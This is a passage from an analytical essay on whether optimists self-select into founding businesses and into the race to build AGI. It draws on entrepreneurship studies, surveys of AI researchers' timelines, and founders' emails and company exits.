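Experienced founders should be more optimistic than new ones if pessimists are much more likely to quit, but less optimistic if founders learn from disappointment. Dawson and colleagues cite a study by Fraser and Greene, who found that self-employed people in Britain expected higher incomes than employees did, but that the difference shrank with experience. This suggests that learning is the stronger influence in ordinary businesses. However, Fraser and Greene had no data on actual incomes, so they could not tell whether the early expectations were too high.

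The American owners may have been learning too, even though those with more years in business were as optimistic as newer ones. As in the five-firm race, the average can hold steady while every individual's belief falls, because the least hopeful leave. To separate learning from departures, a researcher would have to follow the same owners over time, including those who quit.

The British survey did follow people out of self-employment. Those in their last year of it were less optimistic than those who were staying, which is consistent with doubters leaving first. They may also have become less hopeful because they had already decided to leave.

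These leavers reported a greater improvement in their finances over the following year than any other group. This suggests that many of them might have been better off leaving sooner. But people often leave self-employment when they receive a good job offer, and the offer may not have been available a year earlier.

Founders may also learn unevenly from success and failure. Dawson and colleagues found that people became too optimistic after a good year and linked this to a tendency to credit success to skill and blame failure on bad luck, much as Van den Steen's model predicts.

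### Worse odds or better expectations

A founder may start a risky business because she believes the odds are better than other people think, or because she accepts their odds and is willing to gamble. Founders who only tolerate risk will often fail, but their forecasts should be right on average, whereas optimists' results should fall short of their forecasts on average. The British future owners' forecasts were too high, so risk tolerance cannot be the whole explanation.

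In a study cited by De Meza and colleagues, Hvide and Panos treated owning shares and having large personal debts as signs of risk tolerance. People with these characteristics were more likely to start businesses and then earned less. Hvide and Panos take this as a sign that risk-tolerant people accept projects with lower expected returns.

But Balasuriya (2010), in *Optimism and Portfolio Choice*, found in the same British survey that people who overestimated their future finances were also more likely to choose risky investments and had more debt. A person who expects share prices to double does not need much tolerance for risk to buy shares. The people in Hvide and Panos's study may therefore have been unusually optimistic rather than unusually tolerant of risk.

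Gambles with stated odds avoid this difficulty, because a player who knows a coin is fair has no reason to be optimistic about it. Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2016), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship*, offered such gambles to 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees. The entrepreneurs described themselves as less risk averse than the other two groups. When real money was at stake, however, they stood out only in being less averse to losses, not in their attitudes to risk or to unknown odds.

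Loss aversion means that people dislike losing an amount of money more than they like winning the same amount. For example, many people would refuse a coin toss that paid $150 for heads and cost them $100 for tails, though the average result is a gain of $25. A person with little loss aversion would accept it. She might be as cautious as anyone else when choosing between a certain $75 and a 50% chance of $150, because neither option involves a loss. Loss aversion could matter when someone decides whether to put her savings into a company.

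*Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (Holm, Opper and Nee, 2013) compared 700 chief executives in China's Yangtze delta with a control group of 200 people. The executives were no more willing than the control group to accept ordinary risks or unknown odds, but they were more willing to take chances when the result depended on other people, either in a competition or when trusting a partner. Running a company may have taught them to deal with competitors and partners, so this difference could be a result of entrepreneurship as well as a cause.

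The results of these two experiments match much of the older research. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* concludes from several studies that entrepreneurs' risk attitudes are about the same as other people's, and cites one suggesting that entrepreneurs may be more cautious. It warns that the samples contain only entrepreneurs who were still in business. If reckless founders fail first, the survivors will be more cautious than founders in general.

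Wu and Knott (2006), in *Entrepreneurial Risk and Market Entry*, compared how much entry took place in the banking industry under different amounts of uncertainty about demand and about the entrant's own ability. Entrepreneurs behaved cautiously when demand was uncertain, but seemed to welcome uncertainty about their own ability. Wu and Knott attribute this to overconfidence. If the best-run banks in a market do much better than the worst-run ones, a founder who is sure she will run one of the best will find the market attractive.

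*Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* objects that the evidence of overconfidence in Wu and Knott's study depends heavily on banks that failed. Founders who fail will usually have overrated themselves, even when founders as a whole have not. Wu and Knott also inferred founders' beliefs from entry across whole markets rather than asking individual founders.

Another possibility is that people accept the true odds but give small chances too much weight. Suppose a ticket offers a 1% chance of $5,000. Its expected value is $50, so a risk-neutral person would not pay $60 for it. Someone who knows the chance is 1% but treats it as 2% would pay up to $100. She might otherwise be quite cautious about risk.

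Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2015), in *Skewness seeking*, found that both students and executives made riskier choices when a lottery offered a small chance of a large prize, and that a love of risk did not explain this. The same attraction could help explain why inventors persist when six of 1,091 inventions earn extraordinary returns. It would be hard to detect in a survey of beliefs, because a founder drawn to the prize could give the same odds of success as someone who stayed out.

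Founders seem more likely to believe the odds are better than to accept worse ones, particularly when the odds depend on their own ability. The cross-country comparison by Howes and colleagues also suggests this. Lower loss aversion and the attraction of very large prizes probably play a part too. But none of these researchers compared the explanations in a single group of people who had not yet decided whether to start a company, so we can't say what share of entry each accounts for.

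### Chief executives who bet on their own companies

Optimism that reduces a founder's income may still lead to more inventions. Some evidence comes from chief executives of large companies, who often receive stock options, the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. An executive whose job and wealth both depend on one company would usually be wise to exercise profitable options and invest the money elsewhere. If she holds them for a long time, she probably expects the share price to keep rising, so economists use late exercise as a sign of overconfidence.

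In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, Galasso and Simcoe (2011) applied this measure to large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Companies with overconfident chief executives obtained more patents, weighted by how often the patents were cited. The relationship also held within the same company under different chief executives, and it was stronger in more competitive industries.

Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012) used data from 1993 to 2003 in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* and measured overconfidence by executives' stock options and by how the press described them. Companies run by overconfident executives spent more on research and obtained more patents and citations, even relative to that spending. The advantage in innovation appeared only in industries that were already innovative. These companies' share prices were also more volatile.

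An executive may also keep her stock options because she knows about a promising product that outsiders don't. In that case, the product would explain both her confidence and the patents. Boards may hire bold executives when they are about to expand research. Comparing a company with itself over time doesn't fully solve this problem, because a board may change its strategy and its chief executive at the same time.

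More patents also do not necessarily mean more profits. De Meza and colleagues cite research by Malmendier and Tate on why optimistic chief executives are more likely to make acquisitions that reduce their companies' value. An executive who is willing to pay for an uncertain research programme may be equally willing to overpay for a competitor. But she risks less of her own money than the British business owners do, because shareholders bear most of the cost if she is wrong.

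### How far the evidence carries over to a breakthrough

Nearly half of the American owners surveyed in 1985 worked in retail. A new shop may fail, but nobody disputes that shops are feasible, so these owners were optimistic about themselves, their customers or their location. De Meza and colleagues also note that most new businesses start small, stay small and do not innovate. Their study is good evidence that hopeful people are somewhat more likely to become business owners, but it provides very little evidence about whether people who think a technology is feasible are more likely to try to build it.

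The lower earnings of optimists may not carry over either. De Meza and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Levine and Rubinstein, who found that people who set up incorporated businesses earned more than they had as employees, while owners of unincorporated businesses did worse. A laboratory that hires hundreds of researchers is much more like the incorporated businesses. Lenders and investors pay for most of the work, so its founders may also draw good salaries while they pursue the breakthrough, and could be wrong about feasibility without becoming poorer.

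Founders in a race probably learn more slowly than shopkeepers. A shopkeeper can see every week whether customers are buying and look at what happened to similar shops nearby. Someone trying to achieve a breakthrough may work for ten years without a clear sign of whether it is possible, and has no earlier successes for comparison. If learning explains why experienced owners in Britain are less optimistic, founders in a race should stay optimistic longer.

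Entry to a race may also be more selective than entry into business ownership. Future owners made up 7.7% of the British sample and were 0.125 standard deviations more optimistic than the rest. If optimism and readiness to start a business are jointly normally distributed, the correlation between them is about 0.06. If a race attracted only the one person in 10,000 who was most ready to enter, and the correlation were the same, its entrants would be about a quarter of a standard deviation more optimistic than average. That is about twice the gap in the British sample, but still modest.

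A founder's decision to enter a race should depend much more on whether she thinks the goal is feasible than on whether she expects to be better off next year. If the correlation between feasibility belief and readiness to enter were 0.5, the same one person in 10,000 would be about two standard deviations more optimistic than average. The strength of selection in a race therefore depends mainly on this correlation, which studies of ordinary founders do not measure. To estimate it, researchers would have to ask people how feasible they think a technology is before those people decide whether to work on it.

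## Surveys of when AI researchers expect human-level AI

Surveys of AI researchers can show whether people closer to building AGI expect it sooner, as they should if optimists are more likely to take up the work. The surveys cannot show what researchers believed before they chose their field, because researchers are surveyed only after choosing it.

AI Impacts found a two-decade gap between the median predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions. The statements since 2000 include 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from other people. With so few statements, replacing two or three speakers could have moved either median by years.

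The futurists expected human-level AI slightly earlier than the AGI researchers did. If inside knowledge were the only reason people gave earlier dates, the futurists should have given later dates than the AGI researchers, since most futurists presumably know less about the research. But six futurists are too few to be strong evidence.

AI Impacts reasons that selection probably explains at most the two-decade gap, because other biases, such as wishful thinking, would also make AGI researchers' predicted dates too early. This upper limit assumes that expertise does not make people more cautious. If people who work on AGI learn that it is harder than it looks, selection may have produced a larger gap, which experience then narrowed.

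AGI researchers also make public predictions often, which distorts any average of such predictions. They made 13 of the 29 statements by AGI and other AI researchers. If they make up 5% of the field, the average of those statements is about eight years earlier than the average for the whole field would be.

Public predictions can also skew early because people who expect human-level AI later may have less reason to mention it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the hypothetical example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will discuss it, and the rest may never mention it. An early version of the MIRI dataset contained a similar mistake, counting Kurzweil, who bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but not Kapor, who bet against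 him.

AI Impacts very roughly estimates that public statements predict human-level AI less than a decade earlier than survey answers do. This difference could explain part of the gap between the two kinds of researcher if AGI researchers who expect human-level AI later are especially likely not to publicize their predictions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also lists the selection of optimists as a weakness of expert surveys, but it cites AI Impacts for this, so it does not add independent evidence.

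### Thousands of AI authors

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Theirs was the third survey in a series. The fourth, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the fourth survey's main results.

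| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Many researchers must have revised their forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the expected date fell 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. Each survey covers recent authors, so hopeful newcomers to the field could move the date even if nobody changed their mind, but they can't explain a drop this large. If a third of the 2023 authors were new and everyone else still said 2060, the newcomers would have had to say about 2021 on average, two years before the survey, for the overall average to reach 2047.

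The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, some respondents named the year by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the chance for particular years, which implied a date 34 years away. This difference is nearly as large as the one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the MIRI dataset, where speakers answered different questions or made predictions without being asked.

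Grace and colleagues found an even bigger difference when they also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task. The 50% date was 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, the date for occupations was 2098, still 56 years after the date for tasks.

Respondents do not seem to base their dates for human-level AI on forecasts of specific abilities. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date for AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average. AI Impacts thinks selection affects forecasts that rest on personal judgment, and the dates for human-level AI appear to rest on it.

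Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% did in 2024. If researchers who expect human-level AI sooner were more likely to reply, the survey's forecasts would be too early. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes precautions against this. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50. The *FAQ* also reports that about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey.

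AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not replied. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the other respondents. If half of the people invited had studied in Asia, correcting for this would move the overall date about one year earlier. This sort of check can't detect whether people who replied differ in outlook from people with similar backgrounds who didn't.

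A first degree from Asia does not obviously give someone better evidence about AI, so an 11-year difference in forecasts can apparently come from culture or from how people interpret the question.

Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in 2024, because their employers now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Leaving out all of these staff would remove most of the people in the race, but it should hardly affect the overall result. If they are 5% of researchers and expect the milestone ten years sooner than the rest, the average forecast would be about six months later without them.

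Authors also seem unaware of how much they disagree. Their forecasts in 2023 varied widely, yet when Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far they differed from the typical AI researcher, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Aumann's theorem concerns disagreements that everyone knows about, so some of this disagreement may persist even without differing priors, because people haven't noticed it.

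### Company staff and outside forecasters

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers did.

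If hopefulness about a Nobel-level discovery is normally distributed, with the same spread among staff as among adults generally, the average staff member is about 1.6 standard deviations more hopeful than the average adult. That gap is far bigger than the one between future business owners and other British employees.

Selection could in principle explain the whole gap. If Anthropic's staff were the one adult in 10,000 most inclined to work there, a correlation of about 0.4 between that inclination and hopefulness about AI would be enough. But the staff also have more experience of what AI can do. In the same survey, 59% of them said AI cut the time for a task it suits to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work.

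The comparison also combines the effect of working in AI with the effect of working at a company that is trying to build AGI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. It reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI would improve itself and set off explosive growth. Both groups were experts, so general knowledge of AI is less likely to explain the difference, although company researchers may have seen unpublished results. The sample is small, and a researcher can doubt explosive growth and still expect AGI soon.

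The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The superforecasters, who offer another comparison, are people from outside the field with strong forecasting records. The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile. Under this definition, using the system may cost up to five times as much as human labour.

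The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050. Together these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so an even chance comes somewhat later. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but their median year was 2047. They expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, two years earlier than the experts did.

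If experts were selected for optimism and superforecasters were not, the experts should have given the earlier dates. But many of the Institute's experts do not build AI and had no reason to be hopeful about it when they chose their careers. The AI authors surveyed in 2024 gave an earlier date, 2042, for a milestone that sounds harder because it includes physical work. This fits with people who work on AI being more optimistic, though the Institute's question also requires a majority of the panel to agree that AGI has arrived, which could take time.

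Another survey found a different order of optimism among the groups. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises this work by Karger and colleagues, who questioned 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI specialists and the public were somewhat more optimistic about rapid progress by 2030 than the superforecasters. The public's optimism can't come from expertise or from choosing a career in AI. Forecasts also varied widely within each group, so whether someone works in AI is only a weak guide to their forecast.

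None of these surveys directly measures feasibility beliefs, which are about the research now under way. The closest is a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Only 3.9% thought AGI was impossible, but 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Another 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% said they might be. Someone can therefore expect AGI fairly soon and still think the current research has a low chance of reaching it.

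The same poll shows how much answers depend on the definition of AGI. Cybernews described it as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and 22.3% of respondents said such a system already existed. The poll was small and run by a news site, so it is weak evidence of what the whole field believes.

### Why a single survey cannot identify the cause

Suppose a survey finds that staff at AGI companies expect AGI in 2032 and researchers elsewhere expect it in 2045. At least four explanations would fit, and each implies something different about what the staff would have said at other times.

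| Why staff say 2032 | Before joining | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: people who expected AGI early applied | 2032 | 2032 |
| Expertise: they saw convincing unpublished results | 2045 | 2032, until the results go out of date |
| Shared culture: they adopted their colleagues' views | 2045 | Gradually back towards 2045 |
| Promotion: an early date helps their employer | 2045 | 2045, once they have no stake in the company |

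A survey of current staff would find a forecast of 2032 in every case. Several explanations may apply at once, so even a clear change in forecasts after joining would not rule out some selection.

Researchers could learn more by asking job applicants for their forecasts and then following both those the companies hire and those they reject. Both groups wanted the job, so both should show the effect of choosing the field. Only those hired would see unpublished results and work with believers every day. If the two groups' forecasts later diverged, the decision to apply could not explain the change. The companies' hiring choices might, however, if they prefer applicants who respond to new evidence in a particular way.

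Forecasts made before people join AGI companies would still not fully separate selection from expertise. A doctoral student's own experiments might give her good reason to forecast an early date for human-level AI, and that forecast might lead her to apply to one of these companies.

People who leave are not a random sample of staff either. If doubters leave first, leavers will expect human-level AI later than their former colleagues do, even if leaving changed nobody's mind. Others leave for reasons unrelated to doubt. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that one researcher quit Anthropic and warned that the industry had not taken in the stakes of its rush towards superintelligence. Someone who leaves for that reason probably does not think the technology is far off. Researchers would therefore need each person's forecasts from before and after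 they left, and their reasons for leaving.

Promotion is the easiest explanation to test, because people who promote AI in public can give their real estimate in an anonymous survey. Klement suspects that AI specialists forecast more economic growth than other people do partly because they are promoting their own industry. If so, their forecasts should become more modest when nobody can link the answers to them or their employers, whereas sincere forecasts should stay the same.

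### How past forecasts have fared

Researchers can score forecasts against events without having to work out the forecasters' motives. If insiders give early dates because they know more, they should be right more often than outsiders. If their dates come from selection, culture or promotion, insiders should do better only when outsiders were too pessimistic.

The arrival of AGI is a single event, so forecasts of more modest milestones are a better test of forecasting skill. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a human would need. At an 80% success rate, the longest was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a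 result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, so more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert had expected by the end of the year appeared within three weeks.

AI researchers also seem to have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of those problems, and if the proof reported in November 2026 holds up, it came some 24 years before that date, although a mathematician shared the credit with Claude. This is only one of 39 tasks in the survey, and it stands out because progress was so fast. A fair assessment of the forecasts would also count tasks on which progress has been slower, such as wiring a new house, which respondents expected to take 17 years.

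Respondents' overall forecasts have moved earlier in every new survey since 2016. A good forecaster should be as likely to move a date earlier as later, since any predictable change should already be part of the forecast. Three revisions in the same direction, one of them by only a year, are weak evidence that the earlier dates were too late. An older survey makes the trend less clear. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents put the 50% date at around 2040 to 2050, much the same as in 2024, though that survey asked different groups a different question.

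The Institute's forecasters also raised their expectations. The Institute followed 264 experts and superforecasters for nine months as they predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The same people answered both times, so changes in who took part can't explain the increase. The superforecasters' average rose more, which suggests that people without a career in AI had been underestimating its impact more than the experts had.

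Forecasters with very early dates have made the opposite mistake. In early 2025, five researchers at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AGI could arrive by 2027. A year later they judged that progress had been about two thirds as fast as they had expected, and they moved the likely date to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). They may have changed their minds again, because *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the same project that, according to its title, predicts the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all.

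Both the most hopeful forecasters and the more cautious ones have therefore sometimes been wrong. In the METR and mathematics examples, moving everyone's dates later to correct for the selection of optimists would have made the forecasts worse. An outsider who discounts the confidence of company staff also needs to consider whether the people she trusts instead have been too slow to notice progress.

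The predictions that Sacher and colleagues collected may eventually provide a better test. Each person estimated how much of their own job AI would be able to do by 2030, so there will be an outcome to check for each job. The outcomes will still be related, because they all depend on the same few AI systems. But if Anthropic's staff are as wrong about their own work as other people are about theirs, it will be harder to attribute the staff's early dates to expertise.

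## The record of who entered, stayed in and left the pursuit of AGI

Old emails, blog posts and interviews sometimes show what a laboratory's staff believed before they joined, which a survey of current staff cannot. The clearest example is Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported that Legg, who had no company to promote at the time, expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% confidence interval of 2018 to 2036. In 2023 he told TIME that he had first made the forecast more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He took it seriously enough to go back to university and study AI. If he remembers this correctly, his belief came before his expertise, as selection would lead us to expect, but the 2009 forecast shows only that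 it came before DeepMind.

Most AI researchers dismissed Legg's forecast at the time. According to Legg, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured scientists, thought he was "pretty crazy". Both changed their minds in 2023 and predicted human-level AI within five to twenty years. Al Fin was also sceptical in 2009, arguing that human intelligence is not algorithmic and that predictions of AI by 2020 or 2025 were likely to be wrong. Legg was too hopeful about hardware, at least, expecting computers capable of 10^18 calculations a second to be commonplace by 2020. No supercomputer officially reached that speed until 2022.

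Founders of the other leading companies were vaguer when they started. The table compares their statements at or before founding with their later ones.

| Company | At or before founding | Later |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Legg, 2009: human-level AI around 2025–2028 | Legg, 2025: 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 |
| OpenAI (2015) | Altman, 2015: nobody can stop AI from being developed; no date | Sutskever, 2017: a chance of AGI from about 2023–2025; Brockman, 2018: possible within ten years |
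| Anthropic (2021) | First funding announcement: more general and reliable AI; no date | Amodei, 2024: "powerful AI" possibly as early as 2026 |
| xAI (2023) | Musk, at the public launch: superintelligence in five or six years | Musk, 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human within two years |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Founding announcement: superintelligence is within reach; no date | Sutskever, 2025: human-like learning, then superhuman AI, in 5 to 20 years |

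Musk gave his forecast four months after starting xAI, so only Legg's dated forecast clearly came before entry. Forecasts made after entry are poor substitutes, because by then the founders had staff to recruit and money to raise. However, the need to promote their companies did not push every forecast in the same direction. Musk's date moved closer after he founded xAI, while Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and then Safe Superintelligence, now gives later dates than he did in 2017. He seems to have responded to slow progress by postponing the goal rather than giving it up.

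Legg has not changed his forecast date since 2009, but he may have changed what he means by AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* gives his current definition of minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. If he meant something closer to full AGI in 2009, his forecast has slipped by several years.

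Founders who expect a breakthrough to take longer are also less discouraged by early years without one. Legg's interval implies about a 5% chance of human-level AI before 2018, so DeepMind's first eight years without it should have multiplied his odds that it was feasible by about 0.95. A founder who expected a feasible breakthrough to arrive at a constant rate of 10% a year would have multiplied her odds by 0.45. If both were 90% confident of feasibility at the start, Legg would still be almost 90% confident after eight years, while she would be 80% confident.

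### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects early OpenAI emails that became public after Musk, a co-founder and one of the main early funders, sued the company in 2024. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now the chief executive, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that since it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman believed that AI was feasible, but his stated reason for entering was concern about who would develop it first. He did not say that the goal was near, and in its public announcement that December, OpenAI said it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach.

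Two months after the announcement, Musk sounded more optimistic than Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist. Musk thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. He added that it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, so he may have deliberately estimated high. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing.

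By July 2017 Sutskever had become much more hopeful. In an email that OpenAI (2024) released, he wrote that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He thought that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years, and that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough.

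Sutskever gave little weight to the field's long history of failure. People usually judge a problem to be hard because clever people have worked on it without success, he wrote, but earlier attempts at AI may have failed only because computers were too slow. Suppose two people each give AGI a 50% chance of being feasible, then consider 200 racer-years of failure. One believes that each racer-year had a 1% chance of success if AGI was feasible, so she lowers her estimate to 12%. The other believes that no algorithm could have worked on the old machines, so he stays at 50%.

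Some of Sutskever's predictions from that summer had short deadlines, so we can check them. In June he expected OpenAI's program to master the one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 within a month, and it beat the world's best players in two months. In July he expected a physical robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube by September, but in December 2018 Altman was still planning to show this the following year. Sutskever also expected OpenAI to completely solve adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool an AI) by the end of August 2017, but researchers still have not done so.

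Sutskever's bigger predictions were also too hopeful. He expected that within three years robotics would be completely solved, AI would consistently win programming competitions, and AI would prove a long-standing conjecture. None of this had happened by July 2020. His cost estimate of $10 billion was probably also too low. The largest data-centre companies spent about $380 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, though much of that was for ordinary business.

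Private emails can be promotional too. Sutskever was writing to a major funder, and in the same email he argued that OpenAI needed large amounts of capital. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI could happen within ten years, a point he listed under the heading of fundraising. Both men may well have believed what they wrote, but they had reasons to write it even if they didn't.

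Even OpenAI's founders could not be sure of each other's motives. During negotiations in September 2017, after almost two years of working with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that they had not seriously considered the implications of success, because doing so had seemed hubristic. An outsider who infers Altman's beliefs from his presence in the race has much less evidence than they had.

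### Musk's departure and return

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and told its leaders that they were going to fail, but his emails suggest that he didn't leave because he doubted AGI was possible.

The relationship had already broken down over a plan to turn OpenAI into a company. Musk wanted initial control of the company, and Brockman and Sutskever feared this could eventually give him control of AGI. In September 2017 he refused to keep funding what might become someone else's startup. PC Gamer, citing the court documents, reports that he cut his donations sharply that year and, around the time he left, was trying to hire OpenAI's staff for AI work at Tesla.

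On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Andrej Karpathy, who worked for him, estimated that DeepMind might be spending half a billion dollars a year, while its parent company had made about $20 billion in profit in 2016. Karpathy suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. He thought only Tesla could provide money on Google's scale within a decade. Musk agreed, though he considered even Tesla's chance small.

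That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He added that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

Musk therefore doubted that OpenAI could keep up with Google, but he believed Google could succeed and feared that it would. In the five-firm example, a firm that succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year should leave when it thinks the breakthrough has less than a 10% chance of being feasible. If it thinks its own rate is only 0.01, the threshold rises to 100%, so it should leave even if it is certain the breakthrough is feasible.

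The parties give different reasons for Musk's departure from OpenAI. OpenAI says he left because he did not get majority ownership and full control, while SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) cites a conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work. Neither explanation involves doubt about AGI. According to OpenAI's published timeline, Musk said in the January email that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged with Tesla, but the email also named a major expansion of OpenAI as a possible path.

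The trial did not settle who was right, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Outside the court, OpenAI's lawyer spoke of Musk's "long history of very bad predictions", according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk's 0% estimate applied only if OpenAI's resources did not change dramatically, so the company's $852 billion valuation does not necessarily refute it. In March 2019, less than three months after that email, OpenAI announced a new company that could raise billions. Fortune (2024) describes how OpenAI later used Musk's demand for billions as evidence that he had supported such a change.

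Musk started xAI in March 2023, and it is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. He would appear in a list of exits and entries once as each, although he seems to have believed throughout that somebody would build AGI.

### Companies that stopped and founders who carried on

Musk's demand for billions of dollars a year shows how quickly the cost of taking part rose. In July 2017, Sutskever had asked for about $18 million over the next year to expand OpenAI's main computing cluster. Even $2 billion a year is about 110 times that. If the prize stays the same and the cost rises a hundredfold, a firm must believe success is a hundred times more likely to justify staying in. A firm that would once have stayed if it saw a 0.5% chance of success now needs to see a 50% chance, so it may have to leave even if it is as hopeful as before.

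This probably explains several later exits better than doubt does.

| Company | Change of course | What the founders did next |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | Turned to AI services for businesses | Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan joined Microsoft's AI division |
| Adept, June 2024 | Gave up building its own general models to concentrate on a product | David Luan joined Amazon's AGI team |
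| Character.AI, August 2024 | Began to rely more on other companies' models | Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas returned to Google |
| 01.AI, early 2025 | Stopped training the largest models | Kai-Fu Lee stayed to build products on other companies' models |

Adept said that its original plan would have required it to devote much of its attention to raising money. A founder who had lost faith in AGI might say the same, since it is less embarrassing than admitting a mistake. But Suleyman, Luan and Shazeer, whose companies left the race or nearly did, all went on to work on advanced models at much richer companies. Large pay packages may have attracted them, but they would have had less reason to continue the research if they had thought it hopeless.

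Kai-Fu Lee of the Chinese company 01.AI argued that only the largest technology companies could afford to keep training the biggest models, but he did not move to a richer laboratory. Baichuan, another Chinese startup, narrowed its work to medicine. American restrictions on chip exports made training the biggest models harder for both companies, and powerful free models from other developers made it less necessary.

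Free models can raise a firm's exit threshold because side revenue offsets research spending only if it depends on the firm's own research. In the five-firm example, a company that spends $1 billion a year on research and earns $0.9 billion from a chatbot nobody else can match has a threshold of 1%. If a rival releases an equally good model for free, the company can sell the same chatbot without doing the research, so its threshold rises to 10% even though its sales and belief haven't changed. Character.AI also cited the growing supply of other companies' models when it changed course.

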